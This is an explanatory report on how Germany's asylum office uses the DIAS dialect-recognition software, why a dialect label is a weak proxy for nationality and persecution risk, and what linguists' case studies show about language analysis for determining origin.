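# When a classifier's label is a poor stand-in for the question being decided: dialect, nationality and persecution risk

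## What does the decision need to know, and what does the model learn instead?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a voice recording to one of several dialects. Developers train it on examples already marked with a category, called a label, and judge it by how often its output matches the labels of new examples. Authorities and companies then use that output to help decide something else, such as whom to treat, release or protect. The classifier's score does not show whether the label is a good guide to that decision. In asylum procedures, for example, officials use a dialect label as evidence of nationality, which bears on whether a person has a right to protection.

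Suppose a woman asks for asylum in Germany and says she is Syrian, but has no passport. The usual reasons, according to *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026), are that people lose their papers while fleeing, someone confiscates or destroys them, or no authority ever issued any. Staff of the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) ask her to describe a picture in her own language over the telephone. The office's dialect recognition software, DIAS, compares the recording with stored speech and returns a dialect with a probability. It might return Levantine Arabic, a group of dialects spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. The official preparing her interview gets this result on a printed page, but has to decide whether she is Syrian and, if she is, what would happen to her in Syria.

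### The chain of inferences

Five inferences separate the recording from the decision, and they call for different kinds of knowledge.

| Inference | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Recording to dialect | Linguistic | The sounds, words and grammar in the sample |
| Dialect to place of socialisation | Linguistic | Where people speak this way, and how speech changes when they move |
| Place of socialisation to nationality or former habitual residence | Legal | Nationality law and parentage; for stateless people, the facts of residence |
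| Nationality or former residence to risk of persecution | Predictive | Conditions in that country and the applicant's own circumstances |
| Risk of persecution to right to protection | Legal | The refugee definition and its exclusions |

Socialisation means growing up in a community and learning its ways, including its speech. Two descriptions of the software leave this step out. An early, undated part of BAMF's internal instruction for asylum procedures, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, says that the software makes it possible to assign a language or dialect to a region, and that this can help to verify or falsify the country of origin. Vallorani goes straight to the country of origin, writing that the software pinpoints it in percentages. But by BAMF's own account, the result report gives a language or dialect with a probability. Getting from there to a nationality takes two more inferences,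 first to where the applicant was socialised and then to their country of nationality.

BAMF's *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren* (2024), a later edition, describes the output of the office's identification tools as hints that can help establish identity and nationality. The official bases the finding on all the evidence and must put any contradiction to the applicant at the interview. So the dispute is about how much weight such a hint deserves.

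The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) writes guidance for asylum officials. According to its *Practical Guide on Nationality* (2025), language analysis may indicate the place, or one of the places, where an applicant has been socialised by living there for a long time, but it does not establish nationality.

Nationality is a legal bond between a person and a state, and most of the rules that create it have nothing to do with speech. Some states give nationality to children born on their territory, often on further conditions such as the parents' legal residence. Many pass it from parent to child, in some countries only through the father. Suppose two children with local mothers grow up on the same street in a country where only fathers pass on nationality. One child's father is a citizen and the other's is stateless. The children will sound alike, yet the first is a national and the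 second may have no nationality. A person can also hold the nationality of a country she has never entered and speak its language badly. A few states do consider mother tongue when they grant nationality.

The inference still has some value, because most people are nationals of the country they grew up in. EUAA accepts a version of this reasoning. Evidence of long residence does not prove nationality, but it would normally be enough to make a claimed nationality credible if nothing points to another nationality or to statelessness. A dialect that fits the applicant's account therefore lends it some support. That support is weaker where several states share a dialect area, as with Levantine Arabic, or where the family had already moved once before the applicant left.

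For stateless people, the law uses the country of former habitual residence instead of the country of nationality. This is a question of fact that depends on whether the person lived there, for how long and how settled she was. Dialect is a closer proxy for habitual residence than for nationality, since it too reflects where someone has lived. (A proxy is a recorded quantity that people use in place of one they cannot easily observe.) But if someone grew up in one country and then spent twenty years in another, her speech may still suggest the wrong country. European states also disagree about what "former" means. Some take it to mean the country the person fled, some the last country of habitual residence before the application, and others any country where the person habitually lived.

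### What refugee law asks

Officials want to know an applicant's nationality because the definition of a refugee in article 1A(2) of the 1951 Refugee Convention depends on it. UNHCR's *Convention and Protocol Relating to the Status of Refugees* reproduces the definition in full. A refugee must be outside the country of her nationality and have a well-founded fear of persecution because of her race, religion, nationality, political opinions or membership of a particular social group. She must also be unable to rely on her country's protection, or unwilling to because of that fear. A person without a nationality must be outside the country of her former habitual residence and unable to return to it, or unwilling to because of the same fear. The original text covered only the consequences of events before 1951, but a 1967 Protocol removed that restriction.

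Under this definition, nationality determines which country officials assess the claim against. If the woman in the example is Syrian, they have to consider danger in Syria. If she is Lebanese and only grew up in Syria, they have to consider danger in Lebanon, even if all her ties are to Syria. If she has both nationalities, under the Convention officials have to consider both countries, and she is not a refugee if one of them would protect her and she has no well-founded fear that would justify refusing its protection.

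Knowing a person's nationality is not enough to decide their claim. Two women may have the same passport and accent, but one has criticised the people in power in print and the other left to find work. Officials have to forecast what would happen to each woman if she returned, and her accent does not help them distinguish the two cases. Danger alone does not make someone a refugee either. The persecution must be for one of the Convention's five reasons, and the Convention excludes some people, including those whom there are serious reasons to suspect of war crimes. European Union law adds a second status, subsidiary protection, for people who do not qualify as refugees but face a real risk of serious harm.

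The definition uses "nationality" in two senses. As a reason for persecution, it is wider than citizenship, and in EU law it includes membership of a group with its own cultural, ethnic or linguistic identity. The way a person speaks can therefore matter directly to her claim, whatever her citizenship, if it marks her as a member of a persecuted group. A label as broad as "Levantine" is unlikely to distinguish such a group, because a minority's speech may differ from its neighbours' only in detail.

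Nationality also affects the procedure before anyone has examined the individual's risk. For applications lodged since 12 June 2026, EU rules generally require an accelerated examination if authorities across the Union grant protection in 20 per cent or fewer of their decisions on applicants of the same nationality. A wrong inference from dialect to nationality could therefore lead to an accelerated examination based on another nationality's success rate.

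### What the classifier learns

A decision's target question is the one it has to settle. An asylum decision has an intermediate target question, "of which country is she a national?", and a final one, "would she face persecution there?". The classifier's training labels answer neither. In response to a freedom-of-information request, BAMF (2022) wrote that most of the training data for its software came from linguistic institutions that collect speech samples. Its Arabic labels at the time were Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi. These are all names of dialects, although Egyptian and Iraqi are also nationalities. The language list in the early *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren* also contained Latin American Spanish, a single label for the speech of well over a dozen nationalities.

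To test a classifier, developers usually hold out some of the labelled recordings and train the program on the rest. They then run it on the held-out recordings and count how often its output matches the label. If it matches for 90 recordings in 100, its accuracy on held-out data is 90 per cent. This is a sound way to measure how well the program recognises dialects in recordings like those in the collection, but the calculation does not use the speakers' nationalities.

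In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for what the decision-maker wants to know and Y for the label that the data contain instead. Y* is often a construct, meaning a quantity or property that nobody can observe directly. One of their examples is medical need, for which a hospital's records may hold only the cost of care. Risk of persecution is also a construct. Nationality differs somewhat because it is a legal fact that some state's register may well record. It is hidden from the German official only because the papers are missing.

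Building a decision aid then takes two steps. In the measurement step someone chooses how to get from available data to an estimate of Y*. In the prediction step a program learns to predict that estimate from the inputs X, here the recording. Leaving out some further inputs that Guerdan and colleagues allow for, the two steps are:

- measurement: Ŷ* = F<sub>m</sub>(Y)
- prediction: Ŷ = F<sub>p</sub>(X)

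Held-out data can test F<sub>p</sub> but not F<sub>m</sub>, because Y* is not in the data. The measurement step therefore rests on assumptions that need support from elsewhere. Developers who simply adopt the available label also take this step, by assuming that Y and Y* are the same. So, as Guerdan and colleagues point out, strong predictive performance is not enough to show that a model validly predicts the target.

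With dialect software, the step from dialect to nationality happens largely outside the program, when an official reads "Levantine" as support for "Syrian". The held-out test estimates the probability that the output matches the dialect label, P(Ŷ = Y). The official needs the probability that this applicant is Syrian given that the output was Levantine, P(Y* = Syrian | Ŷ = Levantine). The first probability is not enough to calculate the second, which also depends on how many of the Levantine speakers who apply without papers are Syrian, Lebanese, Jordanian or stateless.

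In the social sciences, measurement theory separates reliability from validity. A measure is reliable if it gives the same answer each time under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. If the software returns "Levantine" for all three samples the woman records, that is evidence of reliability. But it would return "Levantine" just as consistently for a Lebanese woman who claimed to be Syrian. Guerdan and colleagues compare poor reliability to statistical variance, or scatter, and poor validity to statistical bias, a consistent error in one direction. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the scatter but doesn't remove the consistent error.

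### Three kinds of failure

When a classifier contributes to a wrong decision, the fault can lie in any of three places.

The model may predict the wrong label. The woman speaks Levantine Arabic and the software returns "Iraqi", perhaps because the line was bad or because the training recordings included few speakers from her area. Held-out tests can find such errors if the test recordings resemble those the software handles in use, and better data or a better model can reduce them.

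The label may also be wrong in the data. For example, someone assembling the speech collection may have entered an Iraqi speaker as Levantine, or two annotators may have drawn the line between the dialects differently. Where the label is wrong, a held-out test counts a correct output as an error and counts a repeat of the annotators' mistake as correct. The remedy is to have competent people check the labels.

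The label can also be right, and the model can predict it correctly, while the decision depends on something else. The woman does speak Levantine Arabic, and she is Lebanese. Neither a better model nor cleaner labels will remove this mismatch between the label and the target question. The "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from work on child welfare, isolates the mismatch by imagining a model that predicts the proxy with perfect accuracy and asking what concerns remain. With a perfect dialect recogniser, the official would know for certain how the woman speaks. Her citizenship would still depend on her parents and on the nationality law of one or more states, and her risk of persecution would depend on what she would face there.

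When a label differs systematically from the target, the difference is called label bias, and it can affect some people more than others. In asylum cases, it would affect people who grew up in exile, whose speech tends to suggest a different nationality from the one they hold. A Syrian who grew up in Egypt, for example, may sound Egyptian in every recording she makes. Such errors are also hard to discover in ordinary casework, because the software runs mostly on people for whom BAMF has no document that could prove the inference wrong. BAMF uses speech recognition mainly when an applicant has no valid passport. Under the 2024 instruction, it skips the analysis if the European visa database shows that a state has already issued the person a visa, because it then regards identity and nationality as settled.

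## How does Germany's dialect software turn a recording into evidence of origin?

DIAS stands for *Dialektidentifizierungsassistent*, or dialect identification assistant. BAMF usually runs it when someone lodges an asylum application, before the interview about why they fled. The office tests applicants aged 14 or over who speak a language or dialect the software covers and who either have no valid passport or substitute document or have papers the office doubts.

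Much of what the public knows about DIAS comes from written answers that Germany's federal government gave to Left Party members of parliament. The government's *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2017) cites section 16(1) of the Asylum Act as the legal basis. That section lets BAMF record a person's speech outside the formal interview to determine her country or region of origin, but BAMF must tell her beforehand.

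### The recording

BAMF's staff tutorial, *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), shows each step. A staff member types the applicant's file number and personal number into a web page, and the system checks that they belong together. It then rings an office telephone and plays a short introduction. After a tone, the staff member hands the receiver to the applicant, who has received instructions through an interpreter and speaks for at least two minutes. Applicants normally describe a picture, though an earlier BAMF instruction also allowed them to talk about anything they liked.

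The staff member presses the hash key to end the recording, and the result then appears on the screen beside quality checks such as the net speaking time and the ratio of speech to background noise. If the software marks one of these "not sufficient", it recommends a new recording. Otherwise the staff member clicks a button to add the report to the applicant's electronic file. No linguist or native speaker checks the analysis afterwards, according to BAMF's *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), the office's reply to a freedom-of-information request.

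At least one early report seems to have used far less than two minutes of speech. In 2018 the Left Party members described a 57-second recording in which the applicant spoke for 25.7 seconds. The government replied in *Einsatz von Spracherkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2018) that it did not have this report and knew of no breaches of the instructions, but it named short speaking time and the small number of stored speech samples as known sources of error.

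### The language models

DIAS compares the recording with language models, statistical summaries of how speakers of each dialect talk. The comparison runs on Nuance Speech Suite, a commercial product that BAMF licenses. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2022) reports that most of the training recordings came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a University of Pennsylvania body that distributes speech and text collections. BAMF obtained a small part through Clickworker, a company that pays people for small online tasks, and also trained the Arabic models on its own anonymised recordings.

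The number of training recordings varies widely by language and dialect. In August 2022 the software had 6,680 recordings of Levantine Arabic, about half of all its Arabic material. It had 1,968 of Egyptian, 1,823 of Maghrebi, 1,812 of Gulf and 1,158 of Iraqi Arabic. For the newer languages it had 5,404 recordings of Pashto, 1,759 of Farsi and 614 of Dari, the variety of Persian spoken in Afghanistan. The manufacturer supplied a further 19 background models, for languages such as Turkish, Hebrew and German, which help the software tell its target languages from others.

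In *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Juliane Beck writes that DIAS analyses a sample using i-vectors, phoneme distribution statistics and syntactic analysis. BAMF keeps the algorithm's documentation internal, so outsiders know only how such techniques work in general.

An i-vector is a list of several hundred numbers that summarises how a recording sounds. A program cuts the speech into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how the sound energy in each is spread over high and low frequencies. It then works out how far this recording departs from a general model of speech built from many speakers. The standard formula is

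M = m + Tw

where m stands for the average measurements in the general model and M for those in this recording. The matrix T, which the program learns from training data, describes the main ways in which recordings differ from one another. The i-vector w gives the amount of each kind of difference in this recording. Two speakers of one dialect should have similar i-vectors in some respects, but a person's voice and the telephone line also affect the numbers. A further step has to learn which differences go with dialect.

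Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish one word from another in a language, and their distribution is how often each occurs. The Arabic word for "heart", for example, is *qalb* in Standard Arabic. Many people in Damascus replace the *q* with a catch in the throat, while many in Baghdad say *galb*. Over two minutes of speech, such habits change how often each sound occurs.

Syntactic analysis examines how speakers put words together. Egyptians typically negate a verb by placing one element before it and another after it, whereas speakers of Gulf Arabic usually use only the one before it.

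The official accounts of the method are hard to reconcile. In December 2017 the federal government wrote that the software did not use machine learning, yet later answers describe how BAMF trained the models. When a member of parliament asked in April 2018 how the software allowed for changes in people's speech over a lifetime, the government answered that the software concentrated on phonetics, so a speaker's acquired competence was irrelevant. This does not explain what happens when a speaker's pronunciation has changed, a possibility that linguists take seriously. By 2022 BAMF was also referring to syntax. It refused to release its data-protection assessment of DIAS, arguing that applicants might practise particular phonetic and syntactic features to sound as if they came from a country more favourable to their claim.

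### From percentages to "supports" or "does not support"

The report gives a percentage for each dialect. In the example on Verfassungsblog, an applicant's speech is classified as 85 per cent Gulf, 10 per cent Levantine and 5 per cent Maghrebi Arabic. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2023) lists all the possible results, which are the five Arabic dialects, Dari, Farsi, "other language" and "other dialect".

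None of these is a country, though some official wording supports accounts that describe the output as one. The contract that BAMF awarded in April 2017 was for recognising the country of origin from speech. A separate BAMF program does work by country, analysing Arabic names and reporting whether a name is common in the country the applicant claims to come from.

An official who reads the report has to consider where people speak the dialect and judge whether this fits the country the applicant named. After the interview, officials are supposed to� enter by hand in the electronic file whether the report supported the applicant's statements, but they don't always do so. By November 2018 the file system held 6,285 reports but only 2,333 such entries, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018). Of these entries, 1,906,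 or 82 per cent, recorded that the report supported the applicant's statements.

The government publishes these entries as percentages, and the Bundesregierung broke them down by recorded nationality in 2022:

| Recorded nationality | Reports supporting the applicant, 2020 | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 89.1% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Algeria | 90.9% | 92.3% | 95.8% |
| Iraq | 87.1% | 88.4% | 84.9% |
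| Syria | 73.0% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| Egypt | 81.8% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Sudan | 64.0% | 53.8% | 29.4% |
| Yemen | fewer than ten cases | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| All | 78.7% | 77.5% | 76.3% |

Each entry records only how an official judged the fit between a dialect and a country, so these figures don't measure how many applicants were truthful or how many results were correct. The software has no separate label for Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic. If a Sudanese applicant's report gives "Egyptian" or "other dialect", the official has to decide whether that supports her account, and two officials may well decide differently. The share for Yemen fell from 91 to 28 per cent between 2021 and the first half of 2022. The applicants, the models or the officials' habits must have changed, but the table doesn't show which.

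The Syrian figures matter most, because Syrians made up about half of those tested in 2021 and 2022. In 2018 the government had put the recognition rate for Levantine Arabic at over 90 per cent. If all the Syrian applicants had spoken Levantine Arabic as clearly as the people in the test recordings, fewer than one report in ten should have failed to support their stated origin, but about three in ten did. Some of these applicants may not have been Syrian, others may have been Syrians who don't speak Levantine Arabic, and some recordings may have been harder to classify than those in the test.

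### Expansion since 2017

Plans for the software became public in March 2017, when a newspaper reported that BAMF would begin trials within two weeks (DW, *Speech software to test refugees' claims of origin*, 2017). Manzotti, in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* (2024), links the tool's introduction to the large number of arrivals in 2015 and 2016 and to the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. The scandal can explain only part of the tool's introduction, because BAMF awarded the contract on 12 April 2017, about two weeks before the case became public. BAMF ordered the work under an existing framework contract, without a tender.

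BAMF tested the software at its arrival centre in Bamberg from April to July 2017, extended the pilot to other offices in September and planned regular nationwide use from April 2018. At first the software covered Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine and Gulf Arabic. BAMF had added Maghrebi by 2022, and it added Dari, Farsi and Pashto at the end of July that year. It stopped using the Pashto model in April 2023. Low accuracy alone does not explain this, because the Pashto model had a higher recognition rate than the Dari and Farsi models, which BAMF kept. BAMF was considering a Kurdish model in 2017 and still planned one in 2022, but Beck's June 2026 list of current languages does not include Kurdish.

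The yearly costs that the German government reported for the software add up to about €4 million between 2017 and August 2022. Speech data were a tiny part of this. BAMF paid the Linguistic Data Consortium €3,721.62 for a package of Levantine Arabic.

BAMF used DIAS 9,923 times in 2020, 15,052 times in 2021, 29,632 times in 2022 and 22,947 times in the first half of 2023. *Registration of the asylum application* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026) cites a later government answer that puts the number at 2,431 for the first half of 2024. First-time asylum applications fell by only about 30 per cent in 2024, which cannot explain most of the drop. The share of reports supporting the applicant rose at the same time, from 81 to 91 per cent. BAMF may have begun to test a different group of people, or the government may have counted differently.

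In 2022 Germany was discussing cooperation on language analysis with Austria, Finland, Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The participants wanted to try exchanging speech samples, and BAMF sent anonymised recordings to the Netherlands for linguists to examine. It demonstrated DIAS in Norway and Switzerland but did not let other states use it. In 2023 EUAA announced a larger plan. According to Manzotti, it wants to build a common European platform over ten years, with an automatic tool for a first assessment and human analysts for a second. As of June 2026, Germany was still the only country using such software on applicants.

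### The published recognition rates

The government's figures for accuracy have moved up and down over the years:

| Date of statement | Language | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Arabic dialects | about 80% (given as an error rate of about 20%) | Bundesregierung |
| December 2018 | Arabic dialects, average | about 85% | Bundesregierung |
| December 2018 | Levantine Arabic | over 90% | Bundesregierung |
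| August 2022 | Arabic dialects, 2017 to 2020 | about 80% | Bundesregierung |
| August 2022 | Arabic dialects, after training in 2021 | about 85% | Bundesregierung |
| August 2022 | Dari and Farsi | 73.07% | Bundesregierung |
| August 2022 | Pashto | 77.7% | Bundesregierung |
| November 2023 | Arabic dialects | about 87% | Bundesregierung |
| June 2026 | Dialects, as BAMF describes them | up to 85% | Verfassungsblog |

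The fullest description of the test dates from 2018. BAMF ran the software on several hundred Arabic recordings that were not part of the model, and counted how often its answer matched the dialect that language experts had validated. Experts also looked at a sample of reports from actual cases, and the government wrote that this confirmed the result. In its 2022 and 2023 answers, the government said only that the Arabic rates come from "overall tests".

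The rates measure how often the software agrees with experts about dialect, on recordings that the experts had been able to classify. They don't establish Manzotti's conclusion that about 20 per cent of applicants receive a wrong result. The true proportion could be higher or lower, depending on which dialects applicants speak and how good their recordings are.

The reported rates are also inconsistent. In 2018 the government reported an average of about 85 per cent. In 2022 it wrote that the rate had stayed at about 80 per cent until 2020 and reached 85 only after BAMF first trained the models in 2021. The two figures may come from different test sets, but without the test data outsiders cannot tell whether the software improved. When the Left Party members asked for the error rate of every dialect in every year, the government gave a single figure for all Arabic dialects. It added that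 no "error rate" in their sense existed because the results were only hints, although it had given one in 2017.

The newer languages raise doubts too. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, Mark Liberman, the director of the Linguistic Data Consortium, said that drawing clear lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless", though he stressed that he was no expert on Persian languages.

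### The case for DIAS and its effect on decisions

BAMF's strongest argument is that dialect is frequently the only indication of where an applicant comes from, apart from her own account, as the German government wrote in 2018. An automatic analysis gives officials that indication before the interview, so they can prepare specific questions about her origin. The government also expects faster procedures, less fraud and greater security, and has called the method independent, objective and scalable.

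The alternative is an origin analysis by a linguist, which BAMF has commissioned since 1998. It requires a separate recording of about 30 minutes. BAMF received 702 such analyses for orders placed in 2016, far fewer than the 15,052 uses of DIAS in 2021. The government says the software has made many of these more expensive reports unnecessary. This is plausible, but when the Left Party members asked how many orders BAMF had cancelled in favour of DIAS, the government replied that it kept no statistics on the reasons for cancellation.

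Officially, DIAS results are only hints. According to Riemer and colleagues, BAMF's internal guidelines forbid officials to grant or refuse protection based on a DIAS result alone. A linguist's report carries more weight, but BAMF commissions one only in exceptional cases, when considerable doubt about nationality remains after the interview. A contradictory DIAS result does not automatically lead to a linguist's report.

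Little is known about how much the results influence decisions. In December 2018 the German federal government had no information on how many unfavourable results had ended in a refusal. BAMF could not tell Beck exactly how officials weigh the report in their final decision. AlgorithmWatch writes that the software has strongly influenced some people's cases, but it gives no numbers.

The effect on the interview is easier to see, because BAMF intends it. Manzotti objects that the software's result comes before the applicant has told her story and so directs the interviewer's questions. Manzotti finds it hard to believe that this does not prejudice the interviewer. In a 2024 study of BAMF's identification tools, Scheel proposes treating asylum decision-making as a socio-technical procedure, in which tools and people together produce what counts as the truth about an applicant. On this view,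 a DIAS report could affect the outcome even where the written decision never mentions it, and a count of refusals that cite the software would miss such cases.

An independent evaluation could answer some of these questions, and the government has long promised one. In December 2017 it expected results from its review of the pilot by the second quarter of 2018 and planned to involve scientists that year. A year later no scientists were involved, and in July 2022 BAMF wrote that an evaluation was "still planned". The technical university TH Nürnberg carried one out in 2024. As of June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog, BAMF had neither published the results nor set a publication date.

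## What can a person's speech show about where they come from?

An evaluation of DIAS could show how reliably the software recognises a dialect, but not what the dialect reveals about the speaker. That matters for origin analysis, which means judging from speech where an asylum seeker comes from. (The literature calls it "language analysis for the determination of origin", or LADO.) Governments began to use origin analysis in the early 1990s. Linguists were raising concerns about its quality by the early 2000s and have argued about it ever since. The argument has mostly concerned human analysts, but much of it is about speech itself and also applies to software.

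The main reference point for origin analysis is the Language and National Origin Group's *Guidelines for the use of language analysis* (2004), which 19 linguists signed. Critics had questioned whether the method was valid, and the signatories wanted to help governments judge when they could rely on it.

### Socialisation rather than nationality

Like EUAA's guidance, the group distinguished between socialisation and nationality. In its view, language analysis cannot reliably determine national origin, nationality or citizenship, because these are political or bureaucratic characteristics with no necessary connection to language. But speech reflects the communities in which people grow up, so an analyst can sometimes draw a reasonable conclusion about the country or countries where a speaker was socialised.

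The signatories accepted that such a conclusion can help an official who also has other evidence. But they wanted the linguist only to advise, leaving the official to judge the person's nationality.

"No necessary connection" is a weaker claim than "no connection". It means only that a person's speech may not match their nationality, and how often this happens varies from place to place. An adult who speaks Icelandic like a native very probably grew up in Iceland and has Icelandic nationality, but few asylum seekers come from countries where speech indicates nationality so reliably.

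The group also asked linguists to express their certainty in words such as "likely" or "highly unlikely" rather than as a percentage, because this kind of analysis does not produce the statistics needed to calculate one. An official who read a DIAS result of "85 per cent Levantine" as an 85 per cent chance that the person grew up in Syria would make the mistake the group warned against.

### How speech and country come apart

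The same language is often spoken on both sides of a border. Ethnic Hazaras speak Hazaragi, a variety of Dari, in both Afghanistan and Pakistan, and ethnic Armenians in Armenia and Azerbaijan share Standard East Armenian. In these cases, according to the Language and National Origin Group, a linguist can often identify the region where someone grew up but not the country. The analyst should know in advance whether any features reliably distinguish the regional varieties, and how to elicit those features without distorting them.

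Without that knowledge, an analyst can misjudge where a speaker comes from. Verified, a Swedish company that analyses speech for the British Home Office, has assessed speakers of Kurmanji, the Kurdish of northern Syria and parts of Turkey and Iraq. It treated the pronunciation *x* instead of *xw*, as in *xarin* for *xwarin* ("food"), as a sign that an applicant did not come from Syria. Matras (2018), in *Duly verified?*, compared this with a database of Kurdish dialects that his team had built. *Xarin* occurs in four of the eight places he lists in Syria and two of the five in Iraq. Verified's own interviewer, a Syrian from Kobani, used both forms in one sentence.

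Many families speak more than one language at home. *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)* (Matras, 2025) describes a 17-year-old who said he came from Qamishli in northern Syria. He talked in Kurmanji for about five minutes with an interviewer from Verified, the company that analysed his speech. The interviewer then told him to speak for a quarter of an hour in his "mother tongue", which in Kurdish is literally "the language of your mother". The boy hesitated and explained that his mother was from Iraq and had spoken to him in Sorani, a different Kurdish language. The interviewer said he could give no further guidance, so the boy spoke Sorani. Verified correctly identified the language as Sorani, but reported that he could not speak Kurmanji and that his speech was "with certainty" inconsistent with his account. The Home Office refused him, then withdrew the decision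 after it saw a full transcript.

Speakers also mix varieties, often without noticing. In Sierra Leone, people use both Krio, an English-based creole, and Sierra Leonean English. Linguists treat them as separate but sometimes cannot decide which one an utterance belongs to, and many speakers do not distinguish between them. If an official asks someone to speak only Krio, that may be impossible.

Displacement adds features from new places to a person's speech. In one of Matras's cases, a Kurmanji speaker came from a Syrian village two kilometres from the Iraqi border, and his family fled to a camp in Iraq when he was eight. He said *diya min* for "my mother", which is more likely in Syria, but used a form of "here" that pointed to Iraq, and he switched between Syrian and Iraqi forms of "she said". Sprakab, another Swedish contractor, noted the Iraqi features and concluded that he was not plausibly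 from Syria. In *Identifying the asylum speaker*, Maryns (2004) found a similar failure in Belgium, where the analysis did not allow for a Kurdish speaker's move from Turkey to Iraq.

The interview can change how someone talks. People adjust their speech towards their listener's, which linguists call accommodation, and speakers of a local dialect may attempt the standard language with an official or interpreter who uses it. An applicant from Aleppo ended everyday words in *-e*, as Syrians do (*sine*, "year"), but used the formal *-a* in phrases such as "the closest city to us". Verified counted the *-a* as evidence of Cairo speech. Matras points out that people in Cairo use only *-a*, so a speaker who alternates between the two fits Aleppo, not Cairo.

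Finally, speech changes after people leave. In a 2014 lecture summarised by the University of Oslo, the linguist Monika Schmid cited adults who had been adopted from Korea by French families between the ages of three and nine, and who could not recognise even simple Korean words. This is an extreme case, because many refugees go on using their language with relatives. Schmid also found that German Jews who emigrated soon after Hitler came to power kept their German better than those who left after the pogrom of November 1938. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but she suspects that trauma weakened people's attachment to the language. If the same is true of asylum seekers, origin analysis will be least accurate for some of the people who most need protection.

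These examples don't show how often the inference fails. Most come from disputed cases, where applicants are bound to have had more complicated lives than asylum applicants in general. Few of these difficulties arise when someone who lived in one Syrian city until last year has a relaxed conversation with another Syrian.

### An applicant from Rwanda and one in the Netherlands

The best-known case is Joseph Mutingira's asylum application, which Blommaert (2009) analysed in *Language, asylum and the national order* using interview records and Joseph's written testimony. A student account, *Summary of "Language, Asylum and the National Order" by Jan Blommaert*, retells his story. Joseph said that he was Rwandan and had grown up speaking English with his parents and siblings. His father restricted the children's lives, and Joseph attended school only briefly. His mother died when he was young.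 Attackers later broke into the house and killed his father and siblings, but Joseph escaped through a window. He moved in with an uncle who transported weapons, and ended up in prison, where his captors beat and raped him when he could not answer their questions. He escaped and reached the United Kingdom.

By then he had some English from home. He had picked up Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, and Runyankole, a language of south-western Uganda, from people around him and from books his uncle gave him. He was not fluent in any of the three. According to *Application for asylum denied because of wrong language analysis*, an article in Tilburg University's newspaper Univers, the interpreter did not recognise him as a native speaker of Kinyarwanda. The Home Office doubted that he was Rwandan and refused him asylum.

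Poor Kinyarwanda is usually a reason to doubt that someone grew up in Rwanda, because nearly all Rwandans speak it, but Joseph had given a specific explanation of why he was an exception. Blommaert argues that a person's range of languages "reflects a life, not just birth", and that the idea of one community with one language makes little sense in a place torn apart by war. He told Univers that refugees from Sierra Leone met the same problem. Authorities rejected some of them for their French accents, not realising that the country had attracted many immigrants from its French-speaking neighbours before the civil war.

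Fluent Kinyarwanda would not have settled Joseph's nationality either. Speakers of Kinyarwanda can understand Kirundi, the language of neighbouring Burundi. *Kinyarwanda and Kirundi* traces how missionaries and colonial governments made two official languages out of a larger continuum of dialects.

Blommaert later counted the case among his few successes. His analysis shows that Joseph's languages were consistent with his account, but it cannot show that the account was true, because the evidence for Joseph's unusual childhood came largely from Joseph himself.

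In the second case, the interview was the problem. *A critical examination of the use of language analysis interviews* (Corcoran, 2004) examines the recorded interview of a West African man who had applied for asylum in the Netherlands. The interviewer chose the topics and controlled who spoke when, so the recording contained little connected speech. The applicant misread these constraints, and the two sides had different ideas of what the conversation was for. When the interviewer asked him to translate "sheep", he heard "ship", so he would seem not to know the word to anyone who looked only at his answer.

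The interview was also meant to bring out features that distinguish one variety from another. Corcoran doubts that anyone could compile a complete list of such features, because speakers use them creatively. For example, West Africans who move between English, pidgin and creole may avoid forms they think sound uneducated. An analyst who expects those forms can then conclude that the speech is not authentic.

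Corcoran argues against using such interviews whenever the question involves dialects, the speech of social groups, closely related languages, or two languages that people in the applicant's claimed community both use. This would rule out almost every Arabic case. The one interview she examines cannot support so broad a rule, because a better interview might have produced a usable sample. But *'But what is the reason why you know such things?'*, a study of five interviews with women seeking asylum, also found difficulties caused by the questioning, including instructions and questions that echoed the woman's previous answer.

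Singler (2004), another signatory of the 2004 Guidelines, was more optimistic. He examined Swiss interviews with people who said they were from Liberia and judged the system reliable, despite some concerns about procedure. His conditions were that linguists know where the relevant linguistic boundaries lie, that those boundaries be compatible with political borders, and that the evaluator have training in linguistics and know the language. Much of the later dispute is about whether contractors meet these conditions.

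### Verified's two hypotheses

The company Verified presents its findings as a test of two hypotheses. Matras obtained 50 of its reports, half on Arabic and half on Kurmanji, from the lawyers of people who said they were Syrian. All dated from 2015 to 2017 and went against the applicant, and the Home Office relied on each one to refuse asylum. The sample therefore shows how the company reached its unfavourable conclusions, but not how often it is right.

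An interviewer calls the applicant by telephone or Skype and asks about home, family, work and food, usually for a little over 20 minutes. Two native speakers then assess the recording. One, typically a Syrian, marks individual sounds, words and endings as consistent or inconsistent with the applicant's stated origin. The other does the same for an alternative origin. A third person, whom Verified calls the linguist, writes the report and rates each origin on a seven-point scale, from high certainty that the speech is consistent with it to high certainty that it is not.

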